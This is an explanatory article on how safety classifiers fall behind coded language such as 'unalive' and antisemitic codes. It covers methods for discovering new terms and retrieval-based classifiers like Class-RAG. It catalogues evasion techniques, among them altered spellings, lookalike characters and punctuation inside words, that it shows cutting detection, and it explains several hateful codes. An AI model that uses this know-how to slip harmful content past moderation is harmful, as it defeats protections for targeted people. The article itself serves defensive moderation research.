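# Keeping Safety Classifiers Current with Coded Language: Updated Knowledge Bases and the Contest with Evaders

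## Coded language and how safety classifiers read it

A safety classifier is a model that labels a message, a prompt or a reply as harmful or acceptable. Social media platforms run these classifiers on users' posts, and AI companies run them on chatbot prompts and replies. People who want to get harmful text past a classifier often switch to coded terms, which are words, spellings, numbers or emoji with a hidden harmful meaning. A classifier trained on last year's messages will tend to miss terms that have come into use since. One proposed remedy is to keep the vocabulary outside the model, in a store of terms and examples that people can add to as new cases appear.

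The verb "unalive", meaning to kill or to die, is an example of coded language that is harmless to print. Grammarphobia's *To unalive, or not to unalive* (2024), a post on an English-usage blog, traces the word to 1812, when it was an adjective meaning unmoved. The verb dates from a 2013 episode of the cartoon *Ultimate Spider-Man*, in which the character Deadpool cannot bring himself to say "the k-word". It began to appear on TikTok in early 2021, and the American Dialect Society named it the 2021 Euphemism of the Year.

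A classifier trained on thousands of labelled messages from 2020 or earlier would have learned that "suicide" and "kill yourself" tend to go with the harmful label. Its training data would have contained "unalive" rarely if ever, and then mostly in the older sense of "unfeeling". A message urging someone to unalive themselves therefore lacks the words that would raise its score. The classifier will probably miss it, though the rest of the sentence may give it away, and a large language model may work out the meaning from "un-" and "alive".

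Two studies suggest that classifiers have trouble with unfamiliar language. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, trained two simple classifiers to spot coded language in social media posts, and never put posts collected under the same keyword in both the training and test data. The more accurate classifier was right 68% of the time, where answering "no code" to everything would have scored 55%, and it caught only about half of the coded posts. These were small models trained on little data, and stronger ones do better. But unfamiliar words can change larger models' answers too. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage of the same meaning, which should not affect whether the sentence is judged hateful. Six of 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of the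 pairs. A few never changed it, but only because they gave every sentence the same label. Most of the coinages had nothing to do with hate, so the test measures how models handle new words in general, and deliberate evasion should be harder for them.

Researchers call it drift when the messages a classifier receives change over time, making its training data less representative. *HALTT* (2026), a paper on building a historical dictionary of hateful terms, cites earlier studies in which hate speech classifiers were much less accurate on text written long before or after their training data.

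### Two kinds of change

Some coded terms are altered forms of known words, such as "w33d" for weed, "dr*g" for drug and "seggs" for sex. A program can often recover the original word using general rules that don't depend on who is talking, like turning 3 into e, filling in a masked letter or comparing sounds.

Other coded terms are ordinary words used with a new meaning. "Accountant" can mean sex worker. "Gammon", a word for ham, is also an insult in British political argument, and Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models miss such uses because the older sense dominates their training data. Spelling rules don't help because the spelling hasn't changed. The defender, meaning the platform, laboratory or team that runs the classifier, has to learn the new sense from the people who use it and then distinguish it from the ordinary one.

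"Unalive" doesn't fit neatly into either category, since the string is old but readers can decode the verb from its parts. Such cases are common in real coded language, and the taxonomy by Firoozfar and colleagues accommodates them. It sorts what they call indirect linguistic encoding by how a reader recovers the hidden meaning, with 11 classes and 33 finer mechanisms. Altered forms fall mainly under "orthographic transformation" and "phonetic substitution", and ordinary words with new meanings under "conventional sign reassignment". The remaining classes include ciphers, blends, nicknames, emoji and borrowings from other languages. About 15% of the 1,737 coded expressions in the data used more than one mechanism. To get 161, for instance, writers shorten Anti-Fascist Action to AFA and replace each letter with its position in the alphabet.

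The same team tested whether describing these mechanisms in a prompt helps a language model find coded posts. They used 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts, 45% of which contained coded language. The table shows the share of coded posts that GPT-5.4 caught for each mechanism.

| Mechanism in the post | No taxonomy in the prompt | With the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling | 80% | 94% |
| Sound-alikes | 65% | 76% |
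| Existing signs with a new meaning | 56% | 71% |

The distinction between altered forms and reassigned words holds only roughly, because sound-alikes, which are altered forms, gave the model nearly as much trouble as reassigned words did. With the taxonomy, overall accuracy rose from 78.5% to 84.3% for GPT-5.4 and by one to three points for two other models. GPT-5.4 also identified 62% of the individual coded expressions, up from 48%, but 29% of what it marked was wrong, up from 21%. Two older, narrower taxonomies made it less accurate than it was with no taxonomy.

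A list of the mechanisms behind coded language should stay useful longer than a list of coded words, because people keep reusing the same mechanisms. But it doesn't include the current coded meaning of a particular word, such as "accountant."

### Who rewords, and why

The mechanism also doesn't indicate a writer's motive, a point Firoozfar and colleagues stress when they warn against using their method for automatic enforcement. At least three groups use coded language.

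Evaders here are people or programs that change the wording of harmful content so that a classifier misses it. They have a reason to probe the classifier and revise whatever it catches. An adaptive evaluation is a test that lets the evading side change its wording after seeing the classifier's response.

Coded language can also show who belongs to a group. In VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe describe how far-right extremist accounts on TikTok use it for this purpose and to get past moderation. In-group language can also be benign. Members of a community may use a slur for their own group with pride or affection, and linguists call such words reclaimed.

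The third group is ordinary users, who reword because they fear a filter, often without knowing whether it exists. In *We are going to kill “unalive”*, the blogger Anil Dash (2026) writes that people may use "unalive" only because they perceive censorship, a perception nobody is willing to test. Some people now use the word even where there is no filter to avoid. Grammarphobia quotes the linguist Adam Aleksic on school essays about Hamlet unaliving himself.

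Algospeak is the usual name for wording that people understand but automated moderation misses, whoever uses it. A filter that penalizes all algospeak will therefore penalize many innocent users. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) proposes that heavier rewording leaves fewer readers who can follow, which would limit how much evaders can disguise their messages.

### Scores and thresholds

A classifier takes in text, and sometimes images, and usually returns numbers. Perspective API, a free service that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, takes a short text and returns a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", and further scores for attributes such as threat and insult. The moderation model described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) accepts text and images and returns one overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm.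 The developer decides how to act on these results. OpenAI's guide *Moderation* suggests filtering the content, sending it to a reviewer or intervening with the account.

A moderation system treats a message as harmful when its score reaches a set threshold. In *Policy Over Purpose*, an audit of moderation systems, Chance and Chang (2026) used thresholds of 0.5 for Google's ShieldGemma and 0.7 for Perspective. The scores alone don't determine where to set the threshold. A Perspective score of 0.8 does not mean that the text is 80% likely to be harmful, or that 80% of readers would object. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real forum, and that researchers picked thresholds study by study, often without reporting them.

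At any threshold, the classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless message that it flags, and a false negative is a harmful message that it lets through. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful messages that it flags. The invented counts below cover 1,000 messages, 100 of which are harmful.

| Situation | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Innocent, flagged | Innocent, passed | Precision | Recall |
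|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 15 | 885 | 80% | 60% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 820 | 50% | 80% |
| Threshold 0.8, after a new coded term spreads | 30 | 70 | 15 | 885 | 67% | 30% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 20 more harmful messages but also flags 65 more innocent ones. In the last row, the writers of half the harmful messages that the classifier used to catch have switched to a term it does not recognize, so recall halves. The number of flagged messages drops from 75 to 45, which a defender who looks only at flagged messages could mistake for a fall in harmful messages. Lowering the threshold is a poor fix, because a message in the new code may score no higher than ordinary chat.

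### From word filters to written policies

The earliest filters did not score messages. On forums, in chat rooms and in online games, a script searched each message for strings on a list, called a blocklist, and deleted or overwrote them whatever the context. A filter for "ass" turns "assistance" into "***istance". Users can evade the filter by putting spaces between letters, but if the operator makes it ignore spaces, it finds "ass" in "as suspected". Blocklists also go out of date, and *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes how they then miss new slurs and flag harmless text.

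Trained classifiers replaced the list with patterns learned from labelled examples. They can assess a whole sentence and handle large volumes of text. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to Hartmann and colleagues. But it scored each text in isolation, so the same words got the same score regardless of who said them or to whom. A trained classifier also learns no new terms after training ends. Jigsaw retrained Perspective, and Hartmann and colleagues accept that changing slurs and coded language justified this, but they object that Jigsaw did it without version numbers or a public record of changes. Perspective closes at the end of 2026.

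Some newer classifiers are language models that read a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from examples that people labelled under it, so a change of policy means retraining. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take both the policy and the content as input and reason about how the policy applies, so changing the rules means editing a document. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still do better, and that reasoning over every message takes time and computing power. Internally, the company uses small, fast classifiers to select content for slower review by a reasoning model.

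A classifier that reads a written policy can still miss new words. A rule against encouraging suicide covers "unalive" only if the model recognises the word, and that knowledge still comes from training. The defender can add the term to the prompt, but how much this helps is an open question. Chance and Chang tested eight language-model systems, plus Perspective, on 300 posts containing slurs that have both reclaimed and hateful uses. No system agreed reliably with the community members who judged the posts. Adding definitions of the two uses to the prompt changed the reasons the models gave more than it changed their decisions. The models presumably knew these slurs already, so the result reflects how well they judge context. A definition may help more with a word the model has not seen before.

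### From a list of strings to a knowledge base

A contextual knowledge base stores coded terms or labelled examples, together with the meanings, contexts and evidence that a classifier needs to tell harmful from innocent use. Each record is called an entry. A blocklist would hold only the word "unalive", while an entry for it might look like the one below. The harmful example is invented, and the innocent one comes from the *unalive* page in Merriam-Webster's slang section.

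| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Form | unalive, unalived, unaliving, un-alived |
| Ordinary meaning | Rare adjective: unmoved; later also "not living" |
| Coded meaning | To kill, to die, to kill oneself |
| Community | TikTok users at first, then social media generally; now also offline, especially among the young |
| Evidence | Dated TikTok posts that Grammarphobia collected; the American Dialect Society's choice for 2021 |
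| Date | Earliest TikTok post quoted: 10 January 2021 |
| Harmful example | "Nobody here likes you, go unalive yourself" |
| Innocent example | "Grandma almost unalived me" (the writer had forgotten to buy bread) |

A blocklist with this word on it would remove the joke about Grandma. It would also miss "un-alived", the spelling on a 2024 museum placard about Kurt Cobain, unless the list included the hyphenated form. With a knowledge base, software finds the entries most similar to an incoming message and gives them to the classifier along with it, a step called retrieval. The classifier still has to judge each message, because an entry written in advance can't settle how to treat it. For example, one of the early TikTok posts reads "i just want 2 unalive myself", after a remark about embarrassment. It is probably a joke, but a platform might reasonably want to offer help in case it is not.

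A classifier also can't use an entry until someone has written it. The update lag is the time between a term's first harmful use and the moment the deployed classifier can use an entry for it. Dictionaries add terms far too slowly to rely on for updates. In December 2024, nearly four years after those first TikTok posts, Grammarphobia could find the verb in only one standard dictionary, and the *Oxford English Dictionary* did not yet have it.

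## Collecting new terms from real cases

Someone has to notice a new term before anyone can write an entry for it. In January 2025 the *Daily Mail* posted a TikTok video about Elon Musk's speech at President Trump's inauguration, and it drew 131,000 comments. For their VOX-Pol study of far-right codes, Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe collected and sorted comments on the video by hand. They found misspelled Nazi slogans, black, white and red squares in place of a flag, and the number 271, which alludes to a false claim that only 271,000 Jews died in the Holocaust.

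The number kept circulating. VOX-Pol's *Hate in Small Portions* (2026), by Wyn Brodersen and Maik Fielitz, describes joke videos about Agartha, a mythical Aryan civilisation inside a hollow earth, in which the number appears on road signs and next to an energy drink. The number comes from a real document that compiles death certificates from several concentration camps, but not all of them.

### From a post to an entry

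Turning such a find into an entry takes several steps. The defender collects posts from users' reports, moderators' past decisions, forums it monitors and outside specialists. A person or a program picks out a word, number or emoji that may have a hidden meaning. Someone then finds out what it means, who uses it that way and since when. Sometimes the meaning is explained in the posts, as under the *Daily Mail* video, where some commenters told others how to use the codes correctly. Reviewers read real examples, and if they decide the harmful use is clear enough, the defender adds an entry. An entry for 271 would need good innocent examples, since most posts containing the number are presumably about prices, bus routes or page numbers.

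User reports and past moderation decisions are the easiest source of new terms, because they come from the defender's own platform and are often already labeled. But users who don't know a code won't see anything to report, so reports are least likely to reveal the best-hidden terms.

Specialist organisations fill part of the gap. The nonprofit CyberWell has monitored Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok and YouTube in English and Arabic since May 2022, according to its *The State of Online Antisemitism 2025*. Meta, TikTok and YouTube treat it as a trusted partner, so it can escalate posts to them and advise their moderation teams. It also keeps an open database of antisemitic content. J-Wire's *Hate in plain sight* reports that CyberWell found 64 TikTok accounts using a phrase that swaps the first letters of a call to kill Jews, and that TikTok removed most of the accounts after CyberWell alerted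 it.

Some specialists' notes are nearly finished knowledge-base entries. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that tracks antisemitism, has a note on a phrase that mocks working women and blames feminism on Jews. ADL gives the phrase's meaning, a variant spelling and the year it caught on (2025), and warns that some people use it to convey other antisemitic or white supremacist messages.

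Platforms vary in how they act on outside reports. They removed about 53% of the posts CyberWell reported in 2025, up from 50% the year before, according to Israel National News. AKVAH's *Tech-giganternes manglende moderation af antisemitisk indhold* (2026) found that Meta and TikTok removed less than half of what the Danish monitoring group reported, with no consistent pattern for either open or coded antisemitism. When CyberWell flagged posts that all used the same Arabic slur, TikTok removed 80%, Meta 59% and X none, according to JNS's *X removed none of reported posts using anti-Jewish Arabic slur*. These figures measure only removals. Removing a post or banning an account doesn't teach a classifier the term, so someone at the platform also has to turn the report into a knowledge base entry.

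### Searching outward from known terms

Reading posts by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the search for candidates. At American University, Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues (2024), in *Coded Term Discovery for Online Hate Speech Detection*, began with 16 seeds, meaning expressions they already knew to have antisemitic uses, such as "New World Order" and "Cultural Marxism". They used a commercial scraping service to collect 659 posts containing these seeds from Telegram, Gettr and other lightly moderated platforms. Their best-performing program then works as follows:

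1. It forms all the two-word and three-word phrases in the posts and keeps those that consist only of nouns, adjectives and verbs.
2. It gives each phrase a TF-IDF score, which is high when a phrase is frequent in one post and rare in the others. It drops phrases whose best score is below average, then keeps the 200 most frequent of the rest.
3. It removes the seeds, any two-word phrase that is part of a longer one, and any phrase with an openly topical word in it, such as "Jewish" or "Zionist", since such a phrase isn't coded. This left 94 candidates.
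4. It compares the contexts of each candidate with the contexts of the seeds.

The last step relies on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that the team trained further on 56,000 posts found with the same seeds. BERT turns a phrase in its context into a vector, a long list of numbers, and phrases that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors. Two seeds were too rare to use, so a candidate's score is its average similarity to the other 14:

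S(t) = [cos(t, s₁) + cos(t, s₂) + … + cos(t, s₁₄)] / 14

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. A candidate passes if it scores above the median candidate. The program repeats the comparison for ten context widths, from one to ten words on each side, and flags a candidate that passes at least nine times.

The team checked the results against three glossaries and searched the web for phrases the glossaries lacked. They found that 29 of the 94 candidates were antisemitic. The program had a precision of 63% and a recall of 83%, which implies about 38 flagged phrases, 24 of them correct. It found "white genocide", which was already in the glossaries, and "FEMA camps", a conspiracy theory about internment, which was not. It also wrongly flagged "plain sight" and "big part". Two versions that looked for common phrases close to the seeds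 did worse. They caught all seven antisemitic phrases among their 52 candidates, but more than 60% of the phrases they flagged were wrong.

A list of 38 phrases is short enough for a person to check in an afternoon, and the team presents the program as an aid to human monitors. If a defender added the list to a classifier without checking it, the classifier would treat "big part" as suspicious. The median rule is another reason for a human check. Half the candidates pass at each width whatever the posts contain, so the program would probably flag something even in a collection with no coded terms. The team chose the nine-out-of-ten rule because it worked best, apparently on the same 94 candidates used to compute the scores, so the scores may be too high.

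The same paper reports that knowing coded terms helps a classifier enormously, but its figures for this are inconsistent. On 132 test posts, a classifier that read whole posts had 83% recall, and one that looked only at coded terms had 97%. Flagging every post that either one flagged reportedly gave 100% recall at 92% precision. But only 37 of the test posts were innocent, and the coded-term classifier's scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 33 of them. The combination would flag those too, so its precision could be no higher than about 74%.

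### Learning what surrounds a drug name

The American University program produces a list of phrases, which can't show whether "speed" means amphetamine in a given sentence. *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (Song, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called JEDIS that learns what sentences about drugs look like, then judges any noun by the sentence around it.

JEDIS needs no hand-labelled training data. The team took 46 unambiguous drug names (the "seeds") from a US Drug Enforcement Administration slang guide and searched for them in two collections of forum posts, one from 46 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) and one from the forum of Silk Road, a darknet drug market that the FBI shut down in 2013. The Reddit collection had 4.8 million usable sentences, about 281,000 of which mentioned a seed. A program labelled words in these sentences. In a sentence such as "I took ketamine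 before the concert", it would mark "ketamine" as a drug and "concert" as something else. It also used random nouns from sentences without seeds as examples of non-drugs.

A classifier trained on these labels could memorise the 46 names. To prevent this, the team replaced the word being classified with a blank, so that the model (BERT again) has to decide whether the missing word in "I took ___ before the concert" is a drug. Once it can do this, it can assess words that came into use after it was trained.

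Some sentences don't give enough away. As the team points out, "Oh boy do I love ___" could end in "ketamine" or "Fridays". JEDIS therefore has a second, smaller part that does see the word, and it combines the two probabilities:

p = α × p(context) + (1 − α) × p(word)

The team kept α between 0.9 and 0.99, because at lower values the system went back to memorising seeds and missed other terms.

For testing, two analysts from a cybersecurity company marked the drug terms in 1,000 sentences that contained no seeds from each collection. The table gives the results for Reddit. F1 is a score that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

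| Method | Judges by | Precision | Recall | F1 | Different terms found, out of 178 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words most similar to the seeds (Word2Vec) | Word list | 89% | 24% | 37% | 32 |
| Words BERT would put in a seed's place | Word list | 59% | 26% | 36% | 17 |
| BERT guessing the hidden word | Context | 52% | 61% | 56% | 98 |
| GPT-4o-mini with detailed instructions | Context | 43% | 79% | 56% | 129 |
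| JEDIS | Context | 67% | 62% | 64% | 101 |

The word lists missed about three quarters of the drug mentions. Most of the improvement over them comes from using context at all. The third method only uses BERT, further trained on the forum, to predict a hidden word, and flags the word if a seed is among the likeliest predictions. On the Silk Road sentences it reached an F1 of 60%, against 63% for JEDIS. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found the most terms, but more than half of what it flagged was wrong. That may be acceptable for collecting candidates, because reviewers can discard the wrong ones but would never see a term that wasn't flagged.

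To turn flagged sentences into a list of candidate terms, the team ran JEDIS over the whole collection and scored each word by multiplying the number of times JEDIS flagged it by the square of the share of its uses that were flagged. A word flagged in 900 of 1,000 uses scores 729, and one flagged in 900 of 9,000 uses scores 9. The formula works on a drug forum, where "speed" usually means the drug. On a general platform, it would push "speed" far down the list, even though words like it need entries.

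JEDIS's results also depend on its seed terms. With a random half of them, recall on Reddit fell from 62% to 34%. Adding around 20 terms that JEDIS had found barely changed recall. A defender can start with a short list, have people check what the system finds and add the good terms as new seeds, though the gains shrink. JEDIS's F1 score fell by five to eight points when it was moved to the forum it wasn't trained on.

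JEDIS also has trouble when a word's meaning is clear but the user's purpose isn't. It flags alcohol and caffeine, and a question about a prescription stimulant may not show whether the writer has a prescription. The team warns that the approach depends on drug terms appearing in distinctive contexts, such as swallowing, dosing and ordering. Hateful codes, by contrast, can appear in almost any kind of sentence.

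### Where to watch, and how early

*Lexical laundering* (Benzoni, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), an extremism research organisation, examines how slang moves from fringe forums into mainstream feeds. ISD used about 1,000 keywords to gather posts from more than 15 platforms between September 2025 and March 2026, and a language model then classified roughly 305,000 of them as antisemitic. Only 30 to 50% of the keyword matches were relevant, which gives a rough idea of how precise a blocklist of the same words would be. About a quarter of the posts came from the anonymous message board 4chan, but ISD kept only a fifth of what it collected there, so Benzoni estimates the true share at around 60%.

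Benzoni follows four terms that have spread to different degrees. A homophobic suffix that 4chan users attach to words for Jews has mostly stayed on 4chan, probably because nobody could mistake it for harmless slang. "Gorillion", an invented number that mocks the count of Holocaust victims, was used at a steady rate in forums for years. Its use on X jumped in October 2023, when the war in Gaza began, while its use on 4chan hardly changed. "Goyslop" started on 4chan as a claim that Jewish elites feed people unhealthy food. It remained almost entirely in forums through 2023 and spread across X, Reddit, YouTube and Bluesky from late 2025. Many people now use it only to disparage processed food, and one wellness creator used it in 37 videos in six months. The suffix "-maxxing" came from forums for men who blame women for their lack of a partner. It has become ordinary slang for self-improvement,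 and extremists now use it to form new antisemitic words.

A defender who had been reading the forums in 2023 could have had an entry for "goyslop" about two years before the surge. But Benzoni notes that most forum coinages die out, so writing an entry for every one would mean reviewing many terms that never spread and removing many old entries later. He suggests treating a sudden mainstream rise in a long-dormant forum word as an early warning. This would take little work, since a platform only has to count words already on its watch list, but the warning comes after the spread has started. Benzoni illustrates the idea with terms whose histories he already knew, so his examples don't show how often the warning would be false. It also wouldn't help much with "-maxxing", where the rise was in harmless use and the hateful compounds came afterwards.

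Looking early may also make new terms easier to detect. Benzoni argues that moderation systems that compare meanings miss a term like "goyslop" once it has spread, because it then appears among ordinary complaints about food and television. Both discovery methods above rely on context that reveals a term's meaning, so they too should work better on a forum where users still spell out the conspiracy. Another ISD study, of violent extremist networks in the US, found most of their antisemitic posts on extremist forums, 4chan and Telegram, and few on X and YouTube.

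The best evidence on which users to watch concerns ordinary slang. Wang, Underwood and Sun (2026), in *From Utterances to Networks*, studied 3,965 terms in 54 subreddits whose moderators keep glossaries, using comments from 2008 to 2018. They built a network for each month by linking users who had commented close together in a thread, then tested what predicted how many people would use a term for the first time the next month. A term gained more new users when its current users tended to connect otherwise separate parts of the community, and fewer when they had many direct ties.

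Individuals showed the opposite pattern. After first encountering a term, users with many direct ties adopted it sooner (a hazard ratio of 1.21, where 1 would mean no effect) and bridging users adopted it later (0.88). So a defender who monitors only bridging users will see a term late, though by then it has a better chance of spreading. Monitoring a community's core gives earlier notice of more terms, including many that will never spread.

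This fits Benzoni's account of people who regularly use both 4chan and X carrying words between them, but only weakly supports it. The link between bridging and spread only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), the networks lie within single subreddits rather than across platforms, and glossaries mostly record terms that caught on. Wang and colleagues also caution that their data can't establish causes.

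The same team used Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model from Google, to count slang uses in roughly 100 million comments. The model received a comment, one term and the term's glossary definition, and identified whether the writer meant the slang sense. Its precision and recall were both 93%. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) also reports success with drug terms. Newer models may therefore be much better than GPT-4o-mini was at telling coded uses from innocent ones, at least once someone has written the definition.

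### What the collectors miss

Every large collection described here started from known words. ISD used keywords, the American University team used 16 seeds, and Brodersen and Fielitz searched TikTok with 34 hashtags. They call hashtags "a keyhole, not a window", since a search finds only what authors chose to tag. These methods miss any group that avoids all the known words. One way around this is a method by the researcher de Kock, described in *IYKYK* (2025), that builds lexicons of extremist in-group language from social patterns and timing in conversations. Experts then check the lexicons. A defender can also have people read a random sample of posts, though a great many of them will be innocent.

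The programs further limit which terms can be found. The American University method considers only phrases of two or three words, so it could not have found "goyslop", "gorillion" or 271. JEDIS first deletes every character outside the basic English set, including all emoji. That would remove the juice box, which CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* lists as a code for Jews because "juice" sounds similar. Both methods analyze only text, but on TikTok the hateful meaning may also depend on a combination of caption, image and sound, each harmless alone.

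Researchers can't see private groups or encrypted chats, so they find a term coined there only after it spreads elsewhere. They can also lose access to public sources. Many of the subreddits JEDIS learned from are no longer accessible because Reddit changed its policy on drug markets.

Some languages are covered better than others. Both discovery programs worked on English text, CyberWell covers English and Arabic, and the *Hate in Small Portions* sample is in German and English. Other languages have some resources, such as a Chinese lexicon of 974 terms, but a small language may have no specialist organisation and few forum posts to train on. *Explain the Flag* (2026) took derogatory terms in Greek, English and French from Wiktionary, a dictionary written by volunteers. Native speakers could review the whole Greek list, but the English and French lists were too long, so Claude Sonnet 3.7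 filtered them and people evaluated its work. A short list is easier to check, but it may be short because fewer volunteers have contributed to it. The paper also found that Wiktionary sometimes lagged behind recent changes in use, especially where a community had reclaimed a slur.

Even with good candidates, reviewers have to agree on which terms count. The two analysts who tested JEDIS agreed closely, with Cohen's kappa values of 0.86 and 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. They had first worked through 100 practice sentences from each collection and written detailed rules. Under those rules, for instance, "bars" counts as a drug term when it replaces the drug's name but not in "Xanax bars", where the name is already there.

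Hateful codes are harder to identify with certainty. Of the 2,446 TikTok posts that Brodersen and Fielitz's team labelled by hand, about 3% were unambiguously antisemitic and another 19% could be read as antisemitic but were ambiguous. A defender who accepts terms based on the second group will have several times as many examples, but also many more disputes. Organisations also use different definitions of antisemitism. ISD used the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's, while the TikTok study cites the Nexus Document, which treats criticism of Israel differently.

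At American University, three coders read each post, followed set rules when they disagreed, and marked the post as unresolved if they still couldn't agree. The team was also unsure about some of the terms its program found, such as "end game," which the program flagged because of a post that called FEMA camps the end game of the New World Order. The strict protocol counted this as an error, but Kikkisetti and colleagues thought the phrase might well be a coded term in that context. The phrase is harmless in a post about chess, so an entry for it would be useful only if it recorded the contexts in which it is suspect.

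## Classifiers that retrieve labelled examples

An entry is useful only if the classifier can find it when a relevant message arrives. An exact search for "end game" would retrieve the entry for chess posts that use the phrase and, like a blocklist, would miss slightly different wordings. Many systems therefore store whole messages with their labels and retrieve those closest in meaning to the new message.

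An embedding model measures that closeness by giving similar messages similar vectors, as BERT did with phrases in the search for antisemitic terms. The defender runs every stored example through the model once and keeps the vectors in an index. When a message comes in, the software computes its vector and finds the examples with the nearest vectors, a step called nearest-neighbour search. Checking every vector in a large library would take too long, so most indexes check only the most promising ones and occasionally miss a close match.

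The table shows what the search might find if someone writes "do us all a favour and unalive yourself". The similarities are invented, as are all the examples except the one about Grandma.

| Stored example | Label | Similarity to the message |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody here likes you, go unalive yourself" | Unsafe | 0.88 |
| "Do us all a favour and mute yourself" | Safe | 0.84 |
| "The world would be better off without you" | Unsafe | 0.76 |
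| "Grandma almost unalived me" | Safe | 0.70 |

The classifier receives the message together with these four examples and their labels. Even if "unalive" never appeared in its training data, it now has one example of the word in an attack and one in a joke, and the message is much more like the attack. But retrieval can also favour harmless examples with similar wording. The request to mute a microphone, in the second row, ranks high only because it shares most of its words with the message. Without the first example, the nearest neighbour would be labelled safe.

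To add an example, the defender computes one more vector and puts it in the index. The classifier itself doesn't change.

### Four examples and one score

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind from Meta, which several later papers build on. The system classifies prompts that people send to generative AI products. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technique of looking up text and adding it to a language model's prompt.

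Each entry in the Class-RAG library holds a prompt, its label, its vector and a short explanation of the label written by a larger language model. The library has a safe part and an unsafe part, and the software fetches the two nearest examples from each, so the classifier always gets evidence for both answers, even if the ten closest entries all have the same label. The classifier is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that the team trained further for this task. In training, it learned to give its answer first, then cite the examples it relied on and explain its reasoning. In use, it stops after the first word to save time, and the probability it gives to "unsafe" is the score.

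Changes to the library take effect within minutes to hours, depending on how fast the index updates, whereas Chen and colleagues put retraining at several days to weeks. Most of that delay presumably comes from collecting and labelling data and testing the new model, since their retraining took less than three and a half hours of GPU time. Someone also has to find and label each library entry, so retrieval shortens only the last part of the update lag, although it needs far fewer examples.

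### How much new examples help

The team trained Class-RAG on CoPro, a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts, and built its first library of 7,050 examples from the same data. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at different score thresholds. The area is 1 if every unsafe prompt scores higher than every safe one, and roughly equal to the share of unsafe prompts in the test if the scores are random.

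Class-RAG scored 1.000 on CoPro's own test prompts, but so did the same Llama model without retrieval. The more useful test was I2P++, an outside dataset, where Class-RAG scored only 0.229 with its original library. Adding 1,691 examples from I2P++ and another outside dataset to the library raised the score to 0.791 without any change to the classifier.

The team also altered the test prompts in eight ways to see whether the gain would survive. The table shows five of them.

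| Test prompts from I2P++ | Original library | With 1,691 more examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.229 | 0.791 |
| Words run together | 0.261 | 0.815 |
| Typing errors | 0.211 | 0.742 |
| Words split by spaces | 0.234 | 0.613 |
| Lookalike characters | 0.165 | 0.549 |
| Punctuation inside words | 0.183 | 0.318 |

Running words together did no harm, but punctuation inside words removed most of the benefit. The punctuation had no effect on CoPro, where the classifier could already recognise the kind of content. It may move a prompt's vector away from those of similar examples, which matters most when the classifier depends on them. If so, a defender could recover some of the loss by cleaning up the spelling before computing the vector.

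These results show that the classifier can adapt to a new kind of content without retraining, but not how it would fare against an evader who responds to the update. The added examples came from the same datasets as the test prompts, though from different portions, and the eight alterations were fixed in advance. I2P++ also takes its unsafe prompts from an existing collection of prompts for image generators and its safe ones from photo captions. A test prompt that reads like a caption will tend to retrieve other captions, all marked safe, so part of the gain may come from recognising the source rather than the harm. This difference in source would not help in a real chat room, where harmful and harmless uses of a coded term come from the same kinds of people writing in the same style.

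A small number of well-chosen examples produced much of the improvement. The team grouped the added examples into clusters and kept only the most central ones, so the smaller libraries still covered the whole range. The score on unaltered prompts was 0.548 with 212 added examples and 0.685 with 850. Giving the classifier more examples per prompt also helped, but the gains levelled off at around eight. Each extra example also makes the prompt longer and the classifier more expensive to run.

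The wrong examples can make a classifier perform worse than it would with none. With no examples, the classifier scored 0.377 on I2P++, compared with 0.229 when it used examples from CoPro. On the other outside dataset, it scored 0.959 with no examples and 0.917 with the CoPro ones. Nearest-neighbour search returns examples even when the library has nothing relevant, and these may only mislead the classifier. *CARO* (2026), a paper on training models to moderate by analogy, makes the related criticism that a system like Class-RAG can draw comparisons only with cases already in its database.

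### When the neighbours have the wrong label

To test how closely Class-RAG follows its examples, Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the library and removed the explanations. The classifier then marked 99.5% of the safe test prompts as unsafe, but only 12.3% of the unsafe prompts as safe. They attribute the difference to Llama's earlier safety training, which left the model with its own knowledge of unsafe content.

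Because of this asymmetry, an example wrongly labelled safe will rarely let obviously harmful content through. But an example wrongly labelled harmful could cause serious problems, and false positives may be hard to correct by adding safe examples. A defender who added the joke about Grandma to stop the classifier from flagging similar jokes might find that it still flagged them. The test was extreme, since all four examples were wrong at once. A library with a few bad labels would do much less damage. The team nevertheless lists the weak response to safe examples as a problem to fix.

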